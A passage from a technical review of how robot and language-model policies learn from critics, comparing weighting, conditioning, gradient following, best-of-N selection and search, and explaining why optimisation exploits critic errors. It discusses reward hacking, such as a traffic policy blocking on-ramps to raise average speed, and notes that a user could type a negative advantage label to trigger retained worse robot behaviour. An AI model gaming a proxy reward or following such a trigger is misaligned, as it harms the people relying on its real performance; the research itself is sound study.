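The open reproduction did run the same policy under both labels. Success fell from 30.8% under the positive label to 21.5% under the negative one, with about 500 trials each, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Rollouts under the negative label tended to hesitate more above the object. So the policy had kept some of the worse behaviour, and changing only the label was enough to produce it. However, success under the negative label was no lower than the 18.2% achieved by the policy trained without labels, so the negative label didn't produce unusually bad behaviour. The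 experiment measured only whether the robot picked up the object, not force, damage or danger, and its failures were missed reaches and timeouts. It therefore can't show whether a policy would retain more harmful behaviour.

The label's form affects who could trigger the behaviour. O'Mahoney and Havoutis append it to the end of the robot's written instruction. If a deployed system used that format, a user could type "Advantage: negative" into a request. The system would normally add the positive label afterwards, and nobody seems to have tested which label the policy would follow. A user couldn't set the label this way if it entered through a separate numerical input, as it does in the network of Wang, Qiu and colleagues.

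Developers can avoid storing the bad behaviour by discarding the negative examples, but the policy then can't learn anything from them. In the wardrobe test, a policy trained only on the frames that the classifier labelled positive opened the door in 38 of 50 trials, while the policy trained on all the frames with their labels opened it in 43. That difference could be luck. The policy trained on all the frames was also faster, taking 43 seconds per success compared with 51.

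## Letting the critic choose actions, and training the policy on its choices

Advantage weighting and advantage conditioning use the critic only to score actions already in the training data. If a better action is missing from the data, neither method is designed to find it. Engineers can also use the critic to choose actions, by following its gradient, picking the sample it scores highest, or using its scores to guide a search through unfinished answers. They can then train the policy to produce the chosen actions by itself.

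The more freedom a method has to propose actions, the less data the critic has about them:

| Use of the critic | What the critic has to score |
|---|---|
| Weighting, filtering or labelling examples | Recorded actions |
| Picking the best of several samples | Plausible actions, which an imitation policy produces but which may not be in the recordings |
| Steering a search | Plausible next steps, though from situations that the search itself has created |
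| Following the gradient | Any action that the policy can be pushed towards |

This ordering is a reasonable first guide to how exposed a policy is to its critic's errors, although one measurement described below complicates it.

### Following the critic's gradient

When an action is a set of continuous numbers, such as the position of a gripper, calculus gives the direction in which the critic's score rises fastest. The standard method, DDPG+BC, combines the gradient-following algorithm DDPG with behavioural cloning. In the notation used so far, the objective that Park and colleagues give for it is to maximise

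E[ Q(s, m(s)) + β log π(a|s) ] over the recorded pairs (s,a),

where m(s) is the policy's average action in state *s*. The first term moves m(s) in the direction that raises the critic's score, while the critic itself stays fixed. The second term is ordinary imitation, which pulls the policy back towards the recorded action. As in advantage weighting, a smaller β trusts the critic more.

Suppose the positions where people gripped a shirt's hem form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and no grip was more than 3 cm from the average. The critic's score rises by 0.1 for every centimetre to the right. If the policy is a bell curve of the same width, the objective is largest when the policy's centre is 0.1/β cm to the right of the recorded average. That is 1 cm at β = 0.1, well within the data, but 5 cm at β = 0.02, where nobody gripped the shirt. In theory, advantage weighting produces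 the same shift. In practice, it sets the policy's centre to a weighted average of the recorded grips, so the centre can't move more than 3 cm.

Park and colleagues saw this difference when they plotted the actions of two policies for a simulated walking robot. The weighted policy's actions clustered near the middle of the range, while the DDPG+BC policy's actions were more spread out. The researchers consider some extrapolation an advantage, because the best action may lie just outside the data. The gradient method also avoids the small effective sample sizes of advantage weighting, since no example gets a very large weight. But it relies on the critic's slope, which can be badly wrong even where the critic's values are nearly right.

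The critic's gradient can also adjust actions while the policy is running. Park and colleagues add one line of code that replaces the policy's action *a* with *a* + η∇ₐQ(s,*a*), where η is a small step size. The change raised performance on many of their simulated tasks. They wanted to improve actions in states that training hadn't covered, but there the critic may be extrapolating about both the state and the action.

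### Choosing among plausible actions

Best-of-N selection needs no gradient. A policy trained by plain imitation proposes N actions, the critic scores them, and the robot performs the one with the highest score. The critic may have to score actions that nobody recorded, but they should resemble recorded ones if the imitation is good. Selection can make an action at most N times as likely as it was under the original policy, because an action with probability *p* appears among the N samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is never more than Np.

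Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a team with a fixed set of recordings should use the critic only to choose actions. Without new practice, nothing corrects the critic when it overrates an action. They therefore train an imitation policy, freeze it, train the critic separately, and combine the two only when the robot acts.

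They also argue that this leaves the critic less to get right, because it only has to rank a few plausible candidates. Stretching all its scores or adding a constant to them doesn't change the ranking. The critic also doesn't need a conservative penalty to lower the scores of actions that the imitation policy would never propose. Lin and colleagues used a plain Q-learning critic with no such penalty, and it raised average success across their six simulated environments from about 14% with imitation alone to about 61%.

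The argument holds when the critic is choosing an action, but less well when it is being trained. With plain Q-learning, a mistake about an unrecorded action can still spread to the values of ordinary actions, as in the earlier example of flinging the shirt. Ranking plausible candidates is also hard. The better of the two mathematics critics tested earlier picked the best of eight candidates only a third of the time.

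With a critic trained by implicit Q-learning, a policy trained on the critic's estimates averaged 47.9% success over 30 tasks, and the decoupled version averaged 68.5%. Most of this improvement may come from choosing among several candidates rather than from freezing the policy. On a puzzle task, the original policy succeeded 32% of the time. Letting the critic choose among four of that policy's actions raised success to 71.6%, and the frozen imitation policy reached 78.2% with 16 candidates. These last two results varied by 8 to 11 points between runs, so the difference between them could be chance. Implicit Q-learning also trains its critic without using the policy's actions, so there was no feedback from policy to critic for freezing to remove.

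The success rate depends heavily on the number of candidates, N. On a task with two cubes, success was 5% with one candidate, 69% with two and 77% with four, but fell to 62% with 32. A random choice among 32 candidates gave 7%, so the critic was clearly useful. Lin and colleagues think that larger samples include more actions unlike any in the data, which the critic tends to overrate. Errors in ranking ordinary candidates could also cause the drop. A team can change N without retraining, and each decision took about half a millisecond at every value Lin and colleagues tried. Changing N can't add a missing behaviour, because the critic can only choose from what the imitation policy proposes.

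Lin and colleagues also measured how often different policies chose actions outside a region meant to contain 95% of an imitation policy's actions. A policy trained by advantage weighting did so 31.3% of the time, compared with 16.8% for one that followed the critic's gradient while staying close to the data, and 6.8% for the imitation policy itself. This complicates the ordering in the table above, which implies that weighting should be safer than following the gradient.

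One possible explanation is that the region contains only typical actions, not every recorded action. Strong weighting can make a rare recorded action common, which takes the policy outside the region even though the action is in the data. The two methods may also have relied on their critics to different degrees. The ordering describes which of the critic's errors can affect the policy, but how far the policy moves also depends on the settings.

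### Searching over partial answers

Best-of-N compares finished actions or answers, but when the reasoning is long, it is useful to abandon a bad attempt earlier. This is easy with language models because adding a given token to a text always produces the same new text. The value of an action, Q(s,a), is then V of the longer text, so a value function for partial answers is enough to guide the search.

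*Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to use a critic during decoding. The first, which is much like ILQL, multiplies each token's probability by exp(V/β), where V is the value of the text with that token added. To save computation, it calculates these values only for the base model's *k* most likely tokens. The second is a beam search that keeps B partial answers, samples B continuations of each, ranks all B² results by value and keeps the best B. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) treats best-of-N, gradient guidance and value-guided beam search as different approximations to the same exponentially weighted distribution.

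Although each new piece of text in a search is plausible given what comes before it, many guided choices together may produce text that the base model would rarely have written. A value function trained only on the base model's text has had few such examples to learn from. It also predicts how good the answer will be if the unguided model finishes it, when in fact the guided model will. Liu and colleagues therefore repeat the training. They sample four answers to each prompt, score them with a reward model, train the value function on the scores, use it to guide the next set of answers, and train it again on those.

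In multi-turn dialogue, GPT-4 preferred the guided answers to the base model's 77.5% of the time. This check is useful because the main results used reward scores, which the value function had learned to predict. Retraining corrects the value function's predictions but not errors in the reward model.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, applied search to the long reasoning that models produce before answering mathematics problems. They trained their value model as follows:

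1. For each of about 45,000 problems, sample 14 solutions from DeepSeek models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.
2. Cut each solution at four random points and have the 1.5-billion-parameter model finish it from there.
3. Label each completion correct, incorrect or unfinished.
4. Train a value model with 1.5 billion parameters to predict the label from every point in the completion.

The value is the predicted chance that the smallest model would finish correctly. The final dataset had 2.5 million completions, and training took 24 hours on 128 H100 processors. The method doesn't require dividing the reasoning into steps or labelling each step.

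During the search, the language model writes in blocks of 4,096 tokens. It writes two continuations of each partial solution, and the search keeps the half with the highest values. At the end, the finished solutions vote on the answer, with each vote weighted by the solution's value. With larger budgets, several such searches run in parallel. The table shows average accuracy on four high-school competitions, the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME and HMMT:

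| Model writing the solutions | Single attempt | Attempts in the budget | Majority vote | Value-guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 19.4% | 256 | 39.7% | 45.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.2% | 128 | 50.5% | 56.4% |
| 14 billion | 49.8% | 64 | 59.6% | 61.0% |

For the smallest model, most of the improvement came from sampling 256 solutions and voting. Using the value model only to weight the final vote gave 43.2%, so steering the search added 2.5 points. The benefit was smallest for the 14-billion-parameter model, and on one of the four competitions a plain majority vote did better. Wang, Zhou and colleagues suggest that the largest model's reasoning may have been too different from the text they used to train the value model.

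With 64 attempts, the guided 14-billion-parameter model matched one attempt by DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and scored 60.8%. But by the paper's estimates of computation per solution, the 64 attempts needed about 24 times as much computation as R1's single attempt.

They estimate that the value model adds only 0.024% to the computation needed to generate text with the smallest model. That figure seems too low because they count only one token per block, whereas a separate network has to process the whole block before scoring it. Processing a block with a 1.5-billion-parameter network takes about as many operations as generating it with a model of the same size, although it is much faster because the network handles the tokens in parallel. The search therefore has a smaller advantage over majority voting at equal computation than they report, at least for the smallest model.

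Two of their other tests suggest it is better not to rely on the critic too often or too completely. Accuracy fell when they used shorter blocks, which give the value model more decisions to make. Steering the search also didn't help when they returned the solution with the highest value instead of taking a vote, in which one overrated solution has less influence. The value model can overrate solutions that merely read well. It scored one with a serious algebraic error at 0.337, higher than flawed solutions that rambled.

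### Search and imitation in AlphaZero

Search has to be repeated for every new problem. Developers can avoid some of this computation by training the policy to imitate the search results. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) calls this expert iteration. The search is the expert, which finds better moves than the network would choose alone, and the network is the apprentice, which learns to imitate them. The improved network then guides a better search. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes the loop as a form of policy iteration in which each improvement looks several moves ahead instead of one.

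The best-known example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a prediction of the game's result. AlphaZero repeats the following steps:

1. From the current position, a tree search simulates many continuations. At each point it follows the move with the highest sum of two numbers. One is the average value found so far after that move. The other is a bonus, which is larger for moves that the network considers likely and that the search has rarely tried.
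2. The search turns the number of times it tried each move into a new set of probabilities, and the program uses them to choose its move.
3. The program plays both sides until the game ends.
4. Training moves the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and its predicted result towards the actual result.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) explains that the search makes each new game slightly better than those already in the training data, which the new games gradually replace. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero started from random parameters and overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training.

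When AlphaZero's critic overrates a move, the program plays it, loses, and trains on the loss, which can correct the critic's error. The search also uses the exact rules of the game, which determine who won. A robot trained on fixed recordings gets no new results, and a language model trained on a reward model's scores gets its results from another learned evaluator. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies AlphaZero's loop to language-model reasoning. In mathematics, a checked final answer can take the place of the game's result, but many other tasks have no comparable check.

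### Policy-agnostic RL

Mark, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Agnostic RL*, use a similar loop for robots, combining sampling with gradients. They wanted one method that could train any kind of policy. With policies that turn noise into an action in several steps, sending the critic's gradient back through all those steps can make training unstable. Other policies output actions as discrete tokens, which have no such gradient. The method avoids both problems by improving the actions first and then training the policy to imitate them:

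1. Sample several actions from the current policy in a recorded state.
2. Keep the few that the critic scores highest.
3. Move each of these a few small steps along the critic's gradient, and accept a step only if the score rises.
4. Pick one of the improved actions, with probability proportional to exp(Q), and train the policy on it with its ordinary imitation loss.
5. Let the robot practise, add the new episodes to the data, update the critic and start again.

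Mark and colleagues used this to improve how well OpenVLA, a VLA with 7 billion parameters, could put a toy cabbage on a plate with a real robot arm. They first trained a critic on 50 of OpenVLA's own attempts, which took about an hour to collect and succeeded 40% of the time. After another 40 minutes of practice and training, the success rate was 70%. They also tested a smaller policy that had learned from ten demonstrations to put a cup on a drying rack. The same method raised its success rate from 55% to 90%, while repeatedly imitating only the successful attempts resulted in 50%.

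The method starts from plausible actions, but the gradient steps can move them outside the data. In a simulated maze with varied recordings, the method failed completely without step 2, while removing step 3 made almost no difference. On a manipulation benchmark with a narrower range of recorded actions, both steps helped. Mark and colleagues therefore recommend always sampling several actions, and using gradient steps mainly when the recorded actions are narrow. But in those cases the critic has the least data about alternatives.

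They limit this risk by using a conservative critic, taking few gradient steps, and starting from actions sampled from the policy. When they replaced the sampling and gradient steps with a stronger optimiser that started from random actions, it found actions that the critic greatly overrated, as a later section describes. Starting from the policy's samples offers less protection over time, because each round of imitation changes which actions the policy is likely to sample.

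### Four rounds of best-of-4

A small calculation shows how quickly this can happen. The earlier critic gives flinging the shirt a 90% chance of success, when the true figure is 5%. Suppose it correctly rates the recorded ways of folding at 60%, and an imperfect imitation policy flings the shirt 1% of the time.

The robot samples four actions, and the critic picks the one with the highest score. It picks a fling whenever at least one of the four is a fling, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%. The engineers then train the policy to reproduce these choices exactly, and repeat the process with the new policy and the same critic:

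| Rounds completed | Flings | Success that the critic predicts | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 60% | 59% |
| 1 | 3.9% | 61% | 58% |
| 2 | 14.9% | 64% | 52% |
| 3 | 47.4% | 74% | 34% |
| 4 | 92.4% | 88% | 9% |

Each round makes flinging at most four times as likely as it was under the previous policy, but it is now 92 times as likely as under the original policy. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) give the general rule that M rounds of best-of-N are equivalent to a single best-of-N^M selection from the original policy. Four rounds of best-of-4 are therefore equivalent to picking the best of 256 actions, although the robot never considers more than four at once.

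Picking the best of many answers takes a lot of compute, so Sessa and colleagues repeatedly train a language model to imitate the best of two answers from a slowly updated copy of itself. Google DeepMind used this method to fine-tune several of its open Gemma models. In the paper's summarisation experiments, training towards a single best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 selection eventually stopped raising the reward, but the repeated version kept raising it. Sessa and colleagues see an advantage in not having to choose N, the number of answers to select from, in advance. This also means the method has no fixed limit on how far the model can move from its starting point, so developers have to decide when to stop.

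They also point out that best-of-N uses only the ranking of the answers, and conjecture that this makes it more robust to reward hacking. Ranking does prevent one enormous score from dominating training, but it wouldn't help in the shirt example. The critic ranks flinging first there, and an estimate of 61% would have the same effect as one of 90%.

New practice data could stop the process early. After the first round, about 4 of every 100 practice attempts would be flings, and nearly all of them would fail. A critic retrained on those attempts should lower its estimate for flings before the second round. If the engineers keep using the old critic, its predictions will go on rising while the robot gets worse.

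## Choosing a method from head-to-head comparisons

A fair comparison of these methods keeps the data and the critic fixed and changes only how the policy learns from the critic's estimates. Otherwise, one method may do better because of a better critic, fresher data or more tuning. Even the controlled comparisons seem to conflict. In one, following the critic's gradient nearly always matches or beats advantage weighting. In another, advantage weighting improves on plain imitation, but following the gradient does not.

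### One critic, three ways to use it

Park and colleagues first trained each critic by methods that don't involve the policy, then used it in three ways: advantage weighting, DDPG+BC (the critic's gradient plus an imitation term), and choosing the best of several actions from an imitation policy. They tested two kinds of critic in each of eight simulated environments, for a total of 16 settings and 15,488 training runs.

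They also separately varied the amount of data used to train the critic and the policy. If the score rises mainly when the critic gets more data, the critic is limiting performance. If it rises mainly when the policy gets more data, the limit is the policy or how it uses the critic.

With scores averaged over these data sizes, the gradient method matched or beat weighting in 15 of the 16 settings, counting scores within 5% of the best as equal. The table shows six of the eight settings in which implicit Q-learning trained the critic. Units differ between rows.

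| Environment | Weighting | Critic's gradient | Best of several samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory data | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| Large maze with varying goals | 51 | 58 | 58 |
| Kitchen tasks | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Hopper | 53 | 52 | 43 |
| Manipulation from camera images | 23 | 20 | 14 |

The gradient's lead was largest on the exploratory data, which contain many different actions, most of them poor. Its lead was usually modest elsewhere, and one of the 15 settings was a tie at zero. Choosing among samples scored higher than weighting in nine settings and lower in six.

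In the maze with varying goals, training the policy on more data improved advantage weighting, while training the critic on more data made little difference at any temperature. The same was true of the gradient method when its imitation term was strong, but when that term was weak, the amount of critic data limited performance. An intermediate setting performed well across the range of data sizes.

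Park and colleagues offer three explanations. First, the gradient method can move slightly beyond the recorded actions. Second, it learns from every example, while weighting may rely on a few. With the smallest maze dataset, weighting at β = 1/3 overfitted severely. Third, a flexible network can end up copying every recorded action, as Kozakowski and colleagues described. Park and colleagues conclude that engineers should always prefer the gradient method.

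That advice depends on how they tuned the methods. For each combination of data sizes, they trained policies at several settings and counted only the best. This is easy in a simulator, but a team with one real robot would have to test every setting on the hardware, including those that make the policy exploit the critic.

Changing the method may also matter less than changing the data. Park and colleagues let trained agents practise on six tasks and measured how far their actions differed from an expert's. In many of the tasks, the difference shrank only in states the agents reached themselves. It stayed flat in states from the training recordings, where the agents had already learned about as much as they could. Recordings of experts with random noise added to their actions cover more situations than clean recordings, and they generally produced better policies.

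### What later comparisons changed

*Beyond Success Rates* (2026) checks whether the gradient method's lead over weighting with one type of critic depended on longer training. The experiment used a cube-manipulation task and drew the learning rate and the strength of the imitation term quasi-randomly. In the original runs, the gradient method had more than three times as many training steps as weighting. When it had 79% as many, its peak score was still higher, at 0.41 against 0.28, but its mean score was not. The gradient method may therefore be better only for teams that can search for good settings.

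*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella et al., 2026) compared three methods on a pretrained robot policy as it practised many tasks at once. The first imitated only the successful episodes. The second froze the policy and used a critic to choose among its actions. The third, from *OGPO* (2026), trained the policy towards actions that the critic rated highly, using an update like PPO's.

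As the practice tasks grew in number and variety, both methods with a critic improved much more on tasks outside the practice set than imitating successes did. Training the policy with the critic also clearly beat choosing among a frozen policy's actions.

These results favour critics, but the comparison doesn't hold the data fixed, because each method collects its own practice episodes. Practice can also correct the critic when an action it rated too highly fails. The results are therefore weak evidence about which method would work best for a team that has only a fixed set of recordings.

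### Conditioning, weighting and PPO on the same robot data

Amin and colleagues compared advantage conditioning with weighting and PPO on folding T-shirts and shorts. All three methods trained on the same robot data as the final π*0.6 policy. Conditioning achieved by far the highest throughput. The other two produced reasonable policies but struggled to improve on the policy used at the start of practice. Weighting reached a reasonable success rate but folded much more slowly. PPO needed a very tight limit on each update to remain stable on old data, and it didn't perform well under that limit.

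Amin and colleagues point out that the data slightly favour weighting and PPO, because the conditioned policies collected better episodes than a weighted or PPO policy would have collected for itself.

The data could also put the two alternatives at a disadvantage, because the mistakes and recoveries in it are those of the conditioned policies. A policy trained by weighting will make somewhat different mistakes, and it never had the chance to collect data on them. In Fujimoto's Hopper experiments, an agent that learned from another agent's experience did much worse than the agent that collected it.

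The weighted policy also started from a different model, π0.6, which was trained by ordinary imitation, while the conditioned policy started from a version pretrained with advantage labels throughout. Some of the difference in results may come from that pretraining. The comparison is therefore good evidence for the whole RECAP procedure, but weaker evidence that conditioning on advantage labels is better than weighting by advantage when everything else is equal.

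Amin and colleagues chose conditioning partly because it uses the poor episodes that weighting largely ignores, and because it doesn't need action probabilities, which flow policies don't readily provide.

### Testing whether the critic contributes anything

A weighted policy can improve for reasons unrelated to its critic, such as extra training. Tang, He and colleagues (2026), in *AWLS*, tested for this by scrambling the critic's output. Their robot policy turns random noise into a movement in one step. They freeze it and train a small network to adjust the noise, so that the policy reproduces the recorded actions with high advantages. In the test, they kept the policy and the small network the same and changed only the weights:

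| Weights on the recorded actions | Average success on four simulated hand tasks |
|---|---|
| No further training | 54.0% |
| All equal | 55.9% |
| Advantages shuffled between examples | 55.3% |
| Best half of the demonstrations only | 60.2% |
| Exponential in the advantage | 62.2% |

Shuffling keeps the same weights but assigns them to actions at random. Since it removed nearly all the improvement, most of the gain seems to come from the critic's scoring of individual actions. Each figure rests on 240 trials, so the two-point gap between filtering and weighting could easily be due to chance. Those two rows also differ in that the filter ranks whole demonstrations, while the weights apply to individual actions.

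Training the same small network to follow the critic's gradient gave no improvement over imitation, contrary to what Park and colleagues would predict. On real robots, Tang and colleagues compared their weighting method with two gradient-based methods that used the same type of critic and the same 70 demonstrations per task. In 100 trials per method, 20 on each of five tasks, weighting succeeded 65 times, the gradient-based methods 51 and 50 times, and the original policy 45 times. After correction for multiple comparisons, weighting's only statistically significant gain was over the original policy.

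The scale of the advantages mattered more than the choice between weighting and filtering. Tang and colleagues rescale each training batch's advantages to between 0 and 1. At a temperature of β = 1/3, this keeps every weight between 1 and about 20 and guarantees an effective sample size of at least 46 in a batch of 256. Across four temperatures, the success rate stayed at about 58% to 62%. Without rescaling, it was about 37% to 49%, worse than with no further training. A team that tries weighting with badly scaled advantages could wrongly conclude that its critic is useless.

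*ValueFormer* (Sa, Stulov and Bhageria, 2026) compared filtering and weighting on a two-armed robot that makes sandwiches. All the policies were trained on the same 985,000 frames, with extra weight on moments when a person had taken over. The control policy used no critic. One alternative gave zero weight to frames the critic marked as failing, and another used exponential weights based on the predicted change in value.

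| | Control | Failing frames removed | Exponential weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwiches completed | 14 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Steps missed or badly botched, of 120 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Ingredients picked up a second time | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The three extra sandwiches could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45), as Sa and colleagues acknowledge, and they tested the policies in separate sessions. They regard the disappearance of repeated picks as the clearest sign that the critic helped. However, the policy from before this round of training made no repeated picks either, so the critic may have prevented a fault that the control's training introduced. The filter and the weights also used different outputs of the critic, one trained to detect mistakes and the other to predict progress, so the test can't show which method makes better use of the same information.

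*SPAR* (Zhao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence on when to filter. Its method trains a second network to correct the actions of a frozen imitation policy. The paper compares exponential weights on all examples with a version that also discards actions of negative advantage. A score of 100 is roughly an expert's performance, and each range covers three temperatures and a version without exponential weights.

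| Data | All examples kept | Negative advantages discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Running robot, partly expert data | 88–91 | 93–97 |
| Hopper, mixed practice data | 89–102 | 91–102 |
| Pen manipulation, narrow data | 56–76 | 65–72 |
| Large maze, rare rewards | 45–71 | 18–40 |

Filtering out examples helped slightly where good data were plentiful. In the maze, the policy may have to join pieces of different attempts because no single recording contains the whole route. The steps that connect those pieces often have advantages near zero, so a small critic error can make the filter remove them. On the pen task, keeping every example gave the best single score, but only at one temperature, while filtering gave steadier scores.

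### Labels and weights in language-model pretraining

For language models, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared the methods from the very start of training. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens and tried to reduce three things: toxic text, personal information, and Python code that breaks the language's style guide. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of code. The team then used the scores in different ways:

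- Filtering discarded documents with a low average score.
- Conditional training put a good or bad marker before each sentence or line, and used the good marker when generating text.
- Reward weighting and advantage weighting multiplied the training loss by an exponential of the score or of the estimated advantage.
- Unlikelihood training lowered the probability of the tokens in badly scored text.

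Conditional training gave the best overall trade-off between behaviour and general ability. General ability was measured by how closely a model's text distribution matched GPT-3's. Conditional training reduced the average toxicity score from 0.0141 under ordinary training to 0.0011, and it was the only method that no other method beat on both measures in any of the three tasks. Filtering also did well and produced the best-styled code, but it reduced general ability more than any other method on two of the three tasks. Both kinds of weighting improved behaviour only slightly and noticeably reduced general ability.

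The poor result for weighting is surprising, because a low enough temperature should make it act almost like a filter on individual sentences. Korbak and colleagues tuned the temperature, so the cause may be unstable training with very uneven weights. On a test of writing working programs, however, both kinds of weighting matched or beat conditional training.

This experiment is better evidence about labels than about critics, because each sentence's score was available immediately and conditional training didn't need to predict future reward. The scorers that supplied the labels also graded the finished models, so a model could do well by producing toxic text that the classifier missed. Korbak and colleagues also used another language model to search for prompts that would provoke bad behaviour. After ten rounds, the conditional models remained up to ten times better than ordinary ones on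 toxicity and personal information, but the search was still finding worse prompts for every method when it stopped.

Labels worked better when training included them from the beginning. On personal information, the conditional model scored 0.0013 with labels from the beginning, 0.0018 with labels only in the second half of training, and 0.0023 with labels only in the last tenth (lower is better). This fits the suspicion that part of π*0.6's lead over weighting comes from pretraining with labels. However, Korbak and colleagues also mention follow-up work from 2023 that got good results on toxicity with markers in only a fraction of the pretraining text. Their own models are tiny by current standards, so the differences may not be the same size in a modern model.

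### Why the comparisons disagree

Methods that rely more on the critic gain more when it is accurate and lose more when it isn't. Park and colleagues trained their critics on exploratory data that included the results of many different actions, so the direction in which the score rose was often a real improvement. Tang and colleagues trained their real-robot critics on 70 human demonstrations per task. Demonstrations rarely include the gripper closing in the wrong place, so such a critic has little basis for its gradient there. It can still identify the recorded actions that led to faster success, which is all that weighting requires.

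An experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows both effects in one system. On the Hopper data, the network that corrects the imitation policy scored 72.7 with weighted imitation alone and 101.9 with the critic's gradient added. To keep its estimates cautious, the critic averaged several networks' predictions and subtracted a penalty for their disagreement. Without the penalty, the score fell to 55.2, below what the policy achieved without the gradient. Removing the penalty also changed the weights on the recorded actions, so the gradient may not explain the whole drop.

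Avoiding the critic's gradient does not fully protect against optimising against the critic. Another version of the method samples several corrections and imitates those that the critic scores highly. On the pen task, this version scored 39.2 without the penalty, which is worse than plain imitation at 50.4, and 76.2 with the penalty.

A method's performance also depends on its settings. When Lin and colleagues varied the strength of a conservative penalty on a two-cube task, the policy stayed closest to the data at a strength of 2 but succeeded most often at 10. Penalties above 10 lowered success, probably because they made good and bad actions harder to tell apart.

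### A decision table

The choices below are starting points, and most rest on one or two studies. The advice on severity of failure is a judgement based on how the methods work, because none of these experiments measured dangerous failures.

| Consideration | Situation | Reasonable first choice | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data quality | Mostly good recordings, with some hesitation | Mild weighting with rescaled advantages | Tang and colleagues |
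| | Plenty of good examples among poor ones | Filtering | Zhao and colleagues |
| | Rare successes that require joining pieces of different attempts | Weighting that keeps every example | Zhao and colleagues |
| | Varied exploration, mostly poor actions | Critic's gradient with an imitation term | Park and colleagues |
| Critic reliability | No better than shuffled advantages | Plain imitation, or filtering by checked outcomes | Tang and colleagues |
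| | Ranks recorded actions well, untested on others | Weighting, filtering or conditioning | These methods score only recorded actions |
| | Also ranks the policy's own proposals well | Selection, then a gentle gradient if trials support it | Lin and colleagues; Park and colleagues |
| Policy type | Large flow-based robot policy with much mixed practice data | Conditioning, with labels from pretraining onwards | Amin and colleagues |
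| | Trained policy that is costly to change | Selection among its actions | Lin and colleagues |
| | Language model in pretraining, with a score for each sentence | Conditioning, or filtering if the bad text must stay out | Korbak and colleagues |
| Cost of failure | Low, in a simulator or with easy resets | Try several methods and strengths, and compare real returns | Park and colleagues |
| | High, with few safe trials | Filtering or mild weighting, with dangerous examples removed | Fewer ways to exploit the critic, and no stored bad mode |

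When two rows point to different methods, critic reliability and the consequences of failure should take priority over data quality and policy type. Suppose a warehouse has years of varied robot data, but people work within reach of the arm. Based on data quality alone, a gradient method would be the better choice, but the team would have to find a safe optimisation strength by watching policies fail near people. It could instead start with weighting and run the shuffled-advantage test in a fenced-off cell. If the real advantages do no better than the shuffled ones, optimising harder against the critic is unlikely to help, and the team should improve the critic or collect better data first.

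## Why optimisation picks out the critic's mistakes

A critic can score most actions accurately and still make a policy worse, because every way of using the critic to shape the policy favours the actions it scores too highly along with the good ones.

### One wrong rating

In the earlier four-action example, the behaviour policy takes all four actions equally often, and their true advantages are +2, 0, −1 and −1. With a correct critic, exponential weights at β = 1 raise the expected advantage from 0 to +1.54. Now suppose the critic rates one of the −1 actions at +3 and gets the other three right. The weights become 7.39, 1, 20.09 and 0.37, so the overrated action gets 20.09/28.84 of the probability, or about 70%. The true expected advantage is

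0.256 × 2 + 0.035 × 0 + 0.696 × (−1) + 0.013 × (−1) = −0.20,

which is worse than plain imitation. The table repeats the calculation at other temperatures. All gains are relative to plain imitation.

| Temperature | Probability of the overrated action | Gain the critic predicts | True gain | True gain with a correct critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 4 | 38% | +0.60 | +0.07 | +0.41 |
| β = 2 | 51% | +1.08 | +0.04 | +0.86 |
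| β = 1 | 70% | +1.59 | −0.20 | +1.54 |
| β = 0.5 | 88% | +1.87 | −0.64 | +1.95 |

As β falls, the predicted gain keeps rising, while the true gain peaks at about β = 3.5 and then turns into a loss. Mild optimisation helps a little because the critic's ratings are still positively correlated with the true advantages (about 0.26).

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this pattern. It calls a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the states and actions that some base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the base policy. In one example, average speed is a good proxy for traffic flow under ordinary human driving. A policy that maximises average speed makes its cars block the motorway on-ramps, which keeps traffic on the motorway moving freely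 but stops the drivers behind them from reaching their destinations.

They also prove a lower bound on the true gain. If *r* is the correlation and each gain is measured in standard deviations of its own reward under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ).

Here χ² is the average of π/μ under the new policy, minus 1, where π and μ are how often the new and base policies visit each state and action. In the four-action example, the bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.05 at β = 4, where the actual gain is 0.07. At β = 1, it allows a loss of up to 0.27, and the actual loss is 0.20. The bound holds only if the new policy never visits a state and action that the base policy doesn't. A team also needs some true rewards to estimate *r*.

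### The winner is usually overrated

Taking the highest of many ratings makes overestimates like the +3 rating likely. Suppose N actions are equally good, and the critic's rating of each one has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Each rating is unbiased, but the highest exceeds the true value by an average of 1.03σ when N = 4 and 2.51σ when N = 100, according to the exact values in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. For N = 1,000, a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives about 3.24σ.

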